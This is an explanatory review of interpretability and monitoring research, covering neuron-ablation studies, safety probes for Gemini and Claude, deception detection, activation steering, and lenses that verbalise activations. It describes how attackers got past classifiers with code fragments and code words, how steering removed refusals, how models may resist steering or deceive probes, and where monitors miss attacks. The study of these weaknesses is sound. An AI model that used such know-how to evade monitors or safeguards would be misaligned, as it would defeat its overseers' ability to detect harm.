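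Yavuz found a clear case of this in Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model. He gave it ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities, with two options each, and measured the margin:

*margin = score of the correct answer − score of the alternative*

For each question, he selected 12 neurons with strong effects. Setting them to zero reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. Zeroing neurons chosen on these questions also reduced the margin by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, he had found part of the mechanism for recalling capitals.

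Then he replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a usual size of about 2.5. So the answer depended on a roughly constant signal from the neurons, and he found no evidence that they carried any information about a particular city. Comparing them with random neurons, the control in the Goodfire example, could not have revealed this.

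### Testing all 4,096 subsets

Yavuz next wrote 20 two-step questions in the style of the Lion King riddle and tested them on three small models. He studied only the questions that a model could answer. For each, he chose 12 neurons and recorded their activations while the model answered the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". He then copied these activations into the model while it answered the full question, "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?". He counted the answer as flipped if the model now preferred the intermediate answer, Simba, to the correct one, Scar.

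A group of 12 neurons has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so he could test them all.

| Result | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions studied | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 chosen neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest neurons that flipped the Lion King answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each flipped the answer | 3 | 7 | 7 |

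The 12 neurons flipped the answer in 28 cases across the three models. Four neurons or fewer were enough in 21 of these cases, and a single neuron was enough in 8. In 17 of the 28, two non-overlapping subsets could each flip the answer. A report that "these 12 neurons change the answer" would be true in all 28 cases but would poorly describe what was needed to change it.

Separate subsets seemed to be more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 where it was higher. When two answers are nearly tied, many small changes can reverse their order. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirming on new questions.

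The neurons he chose were more specific than those in the capital-city experiment. Their effects carried over almost perfectly to rewordings of the same question, but on other two-step questions they typically reduced the margin by only 9–18%. Flipping the answer requires a reduction of more than 100%. A circuit found this way may therefore explain how the model answers one question but not how it handles two-step questions in general.

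Even on the neurons' own question, though, part of their effect came from general disruption rather than from replacing Scar with Simba. Activations copied from an unrelated two-step question typically reduced the margin by 85–92%, which is most of the reduction needed to flip the answer.

This is a small study by one engineer, and the preprint doesn't name a journal or conference that reviewed it. The largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion in Goodfire's example. Yavuz also copied activations instead of removing neurons, and did so only at the last token of the prompt. He did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons and says he has not refuted its result. He favoured neurons with strong individual effects, which makes it more likely that a few will be enough, and could miss neurons that work only in combination. The study's main value is its method, which anyone who publishes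 a small circuit could use.

Yavuz suggests adding three things to such reports: a control that uses activations from other questions, the sizes of the subsets that are enough to change the answer, and the model's original margin. These take little compute for a group of 12 neurons. Goodfire's 18 neurons have 262,144 subsets, and each extra neuron doubles that number, so larger circuits would need sampling.

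### More than one explanation may fit

Other researchers have found that more than one circuit can explain the same behaviour, according to Yavuz's review. Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on toy tasks, where they could list every candidate explanation. They usually found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. In large language models, Chen and colleagues (2026) found circuits with different structures for the same task, all sparse and faithful to the model's behaviour. In one very sparse circuit, no single connection was essential.

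Networks also compensate for damage. Wang and colleagues (2023) found backup attention heads that took over when researchers removed the main ones, and McGrath and colleagues (2023) saw later layers make up for the loss of earlier ones. Ablating a component can therefore lead researchers to underestimate its importance as well as overestimate it. Zhang and Nanda (2024) found that the conclusions of such experiments depend on how researchers alter the activations and what they measure. The conclusions of Yavuz's capital-city test also depended on these choices.

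How much this matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to correct one wrong answer needs a change that works and has few side effects, and may not care whether another change would have worked too. It matters far more when a team wants to remove a dangerous ability, because finding one circuit does not prove that the team has found them all. If the model has a second route to the same behaviour, disabling the first may leave the behaviour intact or let it return under different conditions.

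### What the formal results prove

All the tests so far used particular prompts, so none could guarantee that a stand-in matches the model on untested prompts. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) offers a way to prove such guarantees. Its main theorem is about a checking procedure for one layer. The paper doesn't prove that mechanistic interpretability is impossible, despite its title.

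Suppose T is a transcoder that stands in for a layer's MLP. The procedure tries to certify that

*‖MLP(h) − T(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in a box*

Here h is the layer's input, and a "box" means that each number in h can vary independently within a fixed range. ‖ ‖∞ is the largest difference in any single number of the output. For a sparse autoencoder, h replaces MLP(h). The theorem guarantees that any bound δ the procedure certifies holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the box. A bound that the procedure fails to certify may still be true. Checking time is proportional to the size of the dictionary and the square of the width of the residual stream.

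The guarantee covers only one layer and the inputs in the box, so it doesn't establish that the whole explanation is faithful. Ladner and Althoff built their boxes from the activations that reworded versions of a sentence produced at that layer. To cover a whole model, each layer's possible outputs would have to fit within the next layer's box, which they don't yet. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the box was about five times too small. A small δ shows that two lists of numbers are close, but the entries' labels could still be wrong, and the dictionary could still lack concepts that matter. The checks leave out attention because the researchers consider it easier to interpret, although attention was probably what was missing in the acronym example.

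The experiments in the paper are less encouraging than the theorem. Ladner and Althoff tested how many of the 20 most active entries for a sentence they could displace by rewording it. In the worst layer of GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym left only about 8 or 9 of an autoencoder's top 20 entries in place, and a full rephrasing left about 2. GPT-2's transcoders were more stable, keeping about 16 after a synonym and 11 after a rephrasing. The gap between the stand-ins and the model generally grew in later layers.

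Some of these changes may reflect the model rather than the stand-in, because GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction after 21% of the single-word replacements. There may also be no actual sentence that produces the exact activations in the paper's most alarming example, where the entries related to biology vanished after "someone" became "somebody" in a sentence about culturing a sample. According to the appendix, the researchers found this case by searching the region of activations around such rewordings for a point that suppressed those entries.

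Ladner and Althoff reduced the certified bound by about 90% by retraining an autoencoder for GPT-2 to keep its error small throughout the box. The retrained autoencoder also had 81% fewer active entries, so there was less to read. But they could still guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 entries would remain active under rewording, which they thought was probably because GPT-2 itself is not very robust. They see extending the checks to larger models mainly as engineering, but getting from single layers to a whole model is still a research problem. One of their suggestions is to retrain the model itself so that it is easier to verify.

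### Training models with simpler circuits

Some researchers design models to be readable from the start. Barez and colleagues survey approaches that make the features, the weights or the attention sparse. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most of the weights to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Researchers can then trace a circuit through the model's own parts, with no transcoder and far fewer connections to prune. Leo Gao's team at OpenAI found its very small circuits in these models.

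The trade-off is that a model with most of its weights at zero has fewer adjustable numbers in which to store what it learns, so it will tend to perform worse than an ordinary model of the same size. Elhage and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their toy networks. Researchers could still use a small sparse model to learn what real circuits look like and to test their tracing tools against known answers. But it would not explain how a model that people actually use reached an answer, because that model would have learned its own circuits.

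## Are probes and steering reliable enough to deploy?

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. It can be enough for flagging harmful requests, because that doesn't require an explanation of the model's answer. Steering uses similar information to change what the model does. Both methods are much simpler than circuit tracing, and Google already uses probes in Gemini.

### How a probe works

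A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and uses the logistic function to turn the total into a score between 0 and 1:

*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))*

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and e is about 2.718. If the activations are 1.5 and 0.5, the weights are 2 and −1, and b is −1, then the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the score is about 0.82.

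To train a probe, engineers collect examples labelled harmful or harmless, run them through the model and record the activations. They then adjust w and b, leaving the model unchanged, to reduce the average loss, which is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. A score of p = 0.82 gives a loss of about 0.2 if the example is harmful and 1.7 if it is harmless.

The engineers also choose a threshold, and the probe flags anything that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but causes more false alarms. A score of 0.82 usually doesn't mean an 82% chance that a request is harmful, because harmful examples are far more common in training data than in real traffic.

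Probes add little computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

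An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers in the late 2010s used probes to catalogue what activations contained, such as a word's grammatical category or a sentence's length. They warn that such findings still need careful interpretation. When a probe is used for flagging, this matters mainly if the inputs change, because the probe may have learned a pattern that accompanied harmful requests in the training data but doesn't accompany them elsewhere.

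### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Linear probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly in Smith and colleagues' comparison with sparse autoencoders. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from the same company, applied probes to the harder task of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests can look very similar to legitimate questions from programmers and security staff. Security experts labelled the short attacks and supplied harmless requests that resembled attacks, such as one to explain how hackers breached the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

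Long prompts caused the biggest problem. A standard linear probe averages its scores across all tokens, so a short harmful request barely changes the score of a prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. This probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. A version that smoothed the token scores and took the highest missed only 1.7%, but it wrongly flagged 14% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security.

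Kramár and colleagues reduced both kinds of error with a more complicated design. Their probe passes the activations through a small MLP, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average as its score. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they prompted to classify the same inputs:

| Type of input | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
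| **False alarms** | | |
| Ordinary short coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long coding prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
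| Attacks rewritten as part of a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe and the language model had similar overall weighted error rates, 2.64% and 2.04%, and the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This makes sense for a product in which nearly all requests are harmless, but a probe can have a low weighted error rate and still miss 42% of the attacks that another model has disguised as stories.

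Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either alone. The probe handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Flash. Kramár and colleagues report that such a combination can outperform Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. However, most of the error bars overlap, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

Much of the improvement came from ordinary engineering. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit in the processors' memory. The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data, although the design mattered far more than the starting point. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 designs. This search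 closed about half the gap between a standard probe and the best possible performance.

These findings informed the probes that Google deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The error rates in the table come from test sets, not from the deployed probes, and the tests covered only users' inputs. More engineering made the probes need less compute and work better on long prompts, but Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, which may be impossible to prevent.

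### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Anthropic built its classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used separate language models to screen requests and answers. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

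Attackers still found ways around this kind of system. Some scattered a harmful question across pieces of computer code and had the model put it back together. Others told the model to use code words in its answer, such as calling chemicals "food flavorings". Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with the request, which makes these tricks easier to detect. This classifier used about 50% more compute than the previous system, so they added a probe to reduce the amount needed.

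The probe reads activations from every layer and produces a score at each token while Claude writes its answer. Scoring at every token makes training harder, because the label applies to a whole exchange and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Standard training would penalise the probe for giving that beginning a low score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens and weighted the loss most heavily where the averages were highest. The probe could then give the harmless part a low score with almost no penalty, but a confident false alarm still incurred a large one.

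The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break the safeguards. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly matching the result for a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Mistakes overlapped less between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between two language-model classifiers, so combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining two language models, even though the probe needed almost no extra computation.

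In the final system the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The system then combines their totals before applying the logistic function:

*final total = 0.55 × probe total + 0.45 × classifier total*

Anthropic tested this from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring live traffic without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the Haiku classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The system used about one-fortieth as much compute as running the earlier exchange classifier on all traffic.

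Human testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the system and found one serious weakness in roughly 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. At the earlier rate, they would have found about four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The new system is probably harder to break, but one weakness is too few to estimate how much harder. The testers attacked the probe and the Haiku classifier together, so the result doesn't show how reliable the probe is alone.

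### Why most alarms can be false

A second check can remove many of the false alarms that come from screening for something rare. Suppose a company screens a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its probe catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That makes 80 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones:

*precision = correct alarms ÷ all alarms = 80 ÷ 1,080 ≈ 7%*

Suppose the company sends all 1,080 alarms to a slower classifier that confirms 90% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones. The classifier would confirm 72 correct alarms and 10 false ones, for a precision of 88%. This check takes little compute because it covers only about one conversation in a thousand, but it misses eight harmful conversations that the probe had caught.

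| System | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Probe, then a check that confirms 1% of false alarms | 72 | 10 | 88% |
| Probe, then a check that confirms 20% of false alarms | 72 | 200 | 26% |
| Looser probe (90% caught, 5.5% false alarms), then the 1% check | 81 | 550 | 13% |

The check is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the probe. A classifier may wrongly flag only 1% of ordinary conversations but 20% of those the probe wrongly flagged, because they are unusually confusing. The low overlap between the mistakes of Anthropic's probe and its Haiku classifier therefore matters. Loosening the probe's threshold catches more harmful conversations, but the check then has to be much stricter to keep precision high.

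By the same arithmetic, the Gemini probe's false-alarm rate of 0.7% on ordinary short coding prompts would mean about 7,000 false alarms per million prompts if nothing checked them. Anthropic's system would flag about 500 queries per million, but this 0.05% rate includes both correct and false alarms, so its precision depends on how common harmful queries are. If 100 of those million queries were harmful and the system caught every one, its precision would be 20%.

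Whether a precision of 20% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. At that precision, four innocent users are flagged for every harmful one. Blocking all five answers may be acceptable when the answer could help someone build a weapon, but such alarms would be a poor basis for reporting users to the police.

### Why deception is harder to detect

An expert can usually label a request for help with a cyberattack by reading it. Labelling deception is harder, because the same false sentence could be a lie or an honest mistake. Telling them apart requires knowing what the model represents as true and why it gave the answer, which is part of what researchers want to learn from the probe.

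Researchers can create examples of deception by telling a model to lie, or by putting it in a situation where lying helps it complete a task. They then know which examples are deceptive, but a probe may learn to recognise the instruction or the role-play instead of the deception. It could do very well on similar examples and still miss a model that deceives without being told to.

Kramár and colleagues cite work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) as showing that probes can reliably detect latent deceptive intent. This is encouraging, but such a test can measure reliability only on cases where the researchers already know the answer. A company monitoring a new model would want to find deception that nobody had set up, and it would have no labels to measure how much its probe missed.

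Research on hallucinations, the false statements that models produce by mistake, indicates how badly a probe can transfer. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. One of their measures was the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real cases caught. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that finds almost nothing scores close to 0.

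A logistic probe reading the best single layer detected hallucinations in question-answering examples with an F1 score of 0.93. Its score fell to 0.24 when it applied the directions learned from these examples to more general text. Its accuracy on that text was still 71%, but another method had an accuracy of 67% while correctly flagging almost no hallucinations. Probes that combined all the layers did better, with F1 scores of about 0.94 on question-answering and 0.72 on the general text.

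Performance also depended on the test. The best probes classified about 94% of the question-answering examples correctly, compared with 65% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model prompted to do the same job. On another hallucination test, the best probes scored 68% and GPT-4o scored 67%. Probes can therefore be far more accurate than asking a language model to judge the text, or barely more accurate, and developers need labelled examples to find out which.

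The Gemini probes also failed on some new kinds of input, but Kramár and colleagues could find and partly fix the failures because they had labelled attacks in long prompts and conversations. Nobody has a comparable collection of examples from models that deceived people for their own reasons. A warning from a deception probe can still be a useful reason to investigate, but the absence of a warning is weak evidence of honesty because the probe's miss rate on such deception is unknown. Training a model against a probe can also make the probe less reliable.

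### How steering works

Steering changes a model's activations while it is running, without retraining it. To build a steering vector, researchers often use the method that *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) calls the mean difference. They run prompts with and without a concept through the model, record the activations at the last token, and subtract one average from the other:

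*d = average activation with the concept − average activation without it*

They then add a multiple of d to the model's activations as it generates text:

*h′ = h + αd*

Here h is the original list of activations and α sets the strength. If the averages are (3, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it, d is (2, 0). With α = 0.5, steering adds 1 to the first activation and leaves the second unchanged. A negative α pushes the model away from the concept.

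The vector d includes every average difference between the two groups of prompts. If the prompts about conspiracies are also angrier than the others, adding d may make the model's responses angrier too. Carefully matching the prompts reduces this problem, but researchers have to think of the differences that might matter.

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) lists five other ways to find a direction, including the mean difference and the weights of a logistic probe. So one set of labelled prompts can produce both a detector and a way to change the model's behaviour. But a direction that separates the prompts well won't necessarily steer well, because the model may not use the information that the probe detects.

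### The *Science* study of 512 concepts

Beaglehole and colleagues published the best-known recent study of steering in *Science* on 19 February 2026. They looked for 512 concepts in large open models, including versions of Llama and DeepSeek. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* lists five classes of concept: fears, experts, moods, preferred places, and personas such as the mathematician Ada Lovelace. To find the concept of a conspiracy theorist, the researchers used 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 that weren't.

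Their method, called a recursive feature machine, starts by training a nonlinear predictor to recognise the concept from the activations. For each example, the researchers compute the prediction's gradient g, which has one entry for each activation. They then average over the examples:

*M = average(g gᵀ)*

The matrix M records which directions in activation space affect the prediction most. The researchers use it to retrain the predictor with more weight on those directions, and repeat this several times. The strongest direction in the final matrix becomes the steering vector for that layer. In their earlier preprint, the researchers found that this method could steer towards some concepts that previous methods could not.

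According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the method needed less than a minute on one graphics processor and fewer than 500 training examples to find a concept and steer towards it. It worked in several languages and improved performance on narrow tasks, such as translating computer code from Python to C++. The researchers also found that newer and larger models were easier to steer. Computing power therefore doesn't seem to be an obstacle to scaling, and the method doesn't appear to weaken as models grow.

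The same technique can remove safeguards. When the researchers weakened the concept of refusal, one model gave instructions for using cocaine. MIT News describes another case in which a steered model explained how to rob a bank. Anyone who can download a model's weights could use this method, but customers who can only send text to a commercial model could not. The researchers could not test closed models such as Claude, so their results for large open models may not apply to closed ones.

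Finding 512 concepts is strong evidence that the method works on many subjects, but it doesn't show that steering improves every answer or changes only the intended concept. For example, steering a model towards a conspiracy theorist's outlook can change the factual claims in its answers as well as their tone. One steered model claimed that a satellite image of the Earth was part of a NASA cover-up.

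### Different effects on different prompts

Basic steering adds the same vector whatever the prompt. A vector that makes a neutral answer slightly more cheerful may have no visible effect on a technical answer, or may make an already cheerful one ridiculous. Beaglehole and colleagues had to choose different strengths for different concepts and models. According to UC San Diego, one of their next steps is to adapt the steering to specific inputs.

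A steered answer can also express the concept strongly but fail to answer the question. *From Stories to Features* (2026) used a score that accounts for this. The researchers steered models from three families in both directions along 1,035 pairs of opposing features, with 24 neutral prompts for each pair. To make strengths comparable, they set the size of the push to 10%, 25% or 50% of the typical length of the activations at the steered layer.

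Judges rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the prompt and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

*steering score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)*

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 scores 1.0, although its ordinary average is 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a vector can't score well by making the model repeat a word over and over. The researchers adapted this rating method from the AxBench steering benchmark and concluded that their vectors steered all three families.

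The test was broad, but its prompts didn't favour either steering direction. Safety engineers would often need to steer against a prompt, for example when a user is trying hard to get a harmful answer. Steering can also fail badly on some features and prompts even when the average result looks good, and those failures may matter most for safety.

Models can sometimes recover from steering. McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.3-70B a maths question while steering it towards the unrelated topic of body positions. The model could resist the steering and correct itself, and the researchers linked this to internal features that seem to detect off-topic answers. They tested only harmless topics, so they don't know whether the model would also resist steering towards harmful ones, or whether an attacker could get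 around the resistance.

This makes steering harder to rely on as a safeguard. If a model can counteract steering towards an irrelevant topic, it might also counteract steering that developers added for safety, perhaps only on certain prompts. Developers can tolerate such failures in tests before release because they can discard the failed attempts. In a product, they would have to check the steered answers for remaining harm and new mistakes, and they couldn't tell from the steering itself which answers to check.

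## Can a model's activations be translated into words reliably?

A probe detects only the concept that engineers trained it to detect. Several newer methods turn activations into words without anyone choosing a concept first. They range from a single matrix multiplication to a second language model that writes several paragraphs, and their output is harder to check the more fluent it is.

### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

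The logit lens, which dates from 2020, takes the matrix that turns a transformer's final residual stream into token scores and applies it to the stream at an earlier layer:

*logit lens scores = W · norm(h)*

Here h is the stream at that layer, W is the final matrix, and norm rescales h. The highest-scoring tokens roughly describe what the stream contains. This works fairly well in late layers, where the stream already resembles its final form, but less well in earlier layers because they can store the same information in a different arrangement.

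In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The team, at Anthropic, calculated how a small change to the stream at one layer alters the final stream, both at the same position and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens to get one matrix, J, for each layer:

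*J-lens scores = W · norm(Jh)*

Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and W scores "spider" by the first and "web" by the second. At a middle layer the stream is (0.2, 1), so the logit lens ranks "web" first. If the later layers typically swap the two numbers, Jh is (1, 0.2), and the J-lens correctly ranks "spider" first.

On one question whose answer was "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before showing "Mars" and "red" in later layers. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's output, showed "red" almost from the start and hid the intermediate step, Mars. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three methods on six sets of prompts where they knew which unspoken concept the model needed. The J-lens identified that concept most reliably on all six, though its lead over the logit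 lens was modest on two.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Each token has its own J-lens direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be made by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. To test whether the model uses the J-space, they changed the activations in it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

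The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. To test whether this small part matters more than the rest, the researchers built representations of concepts without the J-lens, split each into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped each part separately.

| Measure | J-space part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| **Naming an item the model was told to think of** | | |
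| Share of the concept's variance | 6–7% | About 93% |
| Swapped-in item reached the top five outputs | 59% | 5% |
| **Two-step questions** | | |
| Share of the concept's variance | 10–15% | 85–90% |
| Answer changed to match the swap | 61% | 28% |

On the two-step questions, the 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also blocked the swap's indirect effects on the J-space. The result for naming items is less surprising, because the researchers defined the directions by their effect on the model's words. That definition did not guarantee that the model would also reason with the directions.

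A word in the readout may have no role in the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer about which language the passage was in, and when asked for a famous author in that language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. The swap had no effect when the model continued the passage, which it still did in fluent Spanish. The readout can also omit information the model uses. The model broke lines of text at about the right width, which requires some record of their length, but no numbers appeared in the readout unless a question called for the count.

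Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" from the neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. They claim that the two function similarly, for example in making information available for both speech and reasoning. They don't claim that models have the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

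Anthropic is less careful in its summary of the work, writing that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" without the J-space but could still recall simple facts. In the experiments, removing the ten strongest directions at each position almost eliminated two-step reasoning and hardly affected multiple-choice exams. But it lowered scores on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, to well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

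Developers could use the J-lens to monitor models at scale by flagging transcripts for review, since it takes only one matrix multiplication per layer. Gurnee and colleagues do not think it is enough by itself, partly because harmful behaviour that has become automatic through training might bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does.

### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has a direction for each token, so it can show "blackmail" only as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues' first remedy was a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that stopped just before the word, and the researchers averaged the activations at that point to get the word's direction. Replacing Tchaikovsky's direction with Beethoven's changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. But someone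 has to choose the words in advance, and the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, a method that avoids the fixed list. It takes high-ranking tokens from the J-lens and has the model complete them with the original text in view, so "black" might become "black hole". It then puts each candidate into a fixed, unrelated prompt, records the resulting activations, and compares them with the activation under study.

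The researchers tested Concept Lens on five open models with 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts that each depended on an unstated concept. It ranked the right concept in its top ten for 36.6% of prompts on average, or 54.5% when it started from a newer token lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. A concept counted as found if it reached the top ten at any of the middle layers, and even by this lenient standard the better version missed nearly half. The main problem was getting the right concept onto the list of candidates. When the researchers added it themselves, it reached the top ten for 80–99% of prompts, depending on the model and the starting lens.

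The completions rely heavily on the text. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models identified the whole concept 89.9% of the time without the activation under study. Concept Lens therefore proposes concepts and scores them in separate steps, so that a concept doesn't score higher just because it is a likely guess. Gong and colleagues also swapped the representations of concepts, which shifted the models' answers in the expected direction. This is evidence that the models use those representations.

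### Training a model to describe activations

A verbaliser can express more than a list of words because it writes sentences. One kind, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several at Anthropic. The training works like this:

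1. Run a conversation with a known property through the target model, and record an activation. For example, an instruction might make the assistant talk about quantum mechanics.
2. Put the activation into a second model's prompt in place of one token, and leave out the conversation.
3. Ask a question that the conversation answers, such as how the assistant engages the user.
4. Train the second model to give the known answer.

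An oracle can learn only from examples whose answers researchers already know, and must then generalise to cases where they don't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% either way. The oracles also confidently made things up. When the team asked one about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it produced an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. The researchers found such errors hard to recognise, because an oracle can build a plausible answer around the question.

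The natural language autoencoder needs no questions or known answers. It consists of a verbaliser, which turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the target model.

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each.
2. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the target model's activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
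3. The verbaliser then describes new activations, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild each one from its description.
4. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions that lead to smaller errors more likely, while the reconstructor learns to reduce its own error.

The error is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations, as in a sparse autoencoder. Explained variance rose from about 0.3–0.4 after the second step to 0.6–0.8 by the end of training. The method relies on rebuilding activations because, as Anthropic acknowledges, nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description directly.

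### Why false sentences survive training

The reconstruction error scores the whole description, so it doesn't show whether each sentence is true. In one example, the target model was processing a text about Korean historical records. The description included the false claim that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of such records. That claim could still improve the reconstruction by indicating that the text was about Korean history.

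Suppose a description explains 70% of the variance in an activation. Deleting a true sentence about Korean history might reduce this to 62%, and deleting a false one to 68%. Training would then favour keeping both. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this pattern on average when they deleted claims one at a time. Removing true claims reduced the explained variance most, but removing false claims related to the text reduced it more than removing unrelated false claims. The results for individual texts were too noisy to identify which claims were false.

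The verbaliser and reconstructor could also develop a private code. In early runs without the summaries from Claude, some descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The final versions showed little sign of a code, since paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French increased reconstruction error only slightly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions still contained false claims about the text at a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat throughout training while reconstruction improved. Descriptions were more reliable about a text's general theme than about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and don't rely on single statements. They could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, which anyone can check.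 Nobody knows the error rate for claims about what the model was planning or suspecting, the claims a safety team would most want to read.

The researchers also used five tasks where they could work out what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that a language model given the original text would do well on all five tasks, so these scores can't show that the activations reveal anything the text doesn't.

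### Reading or guessing?

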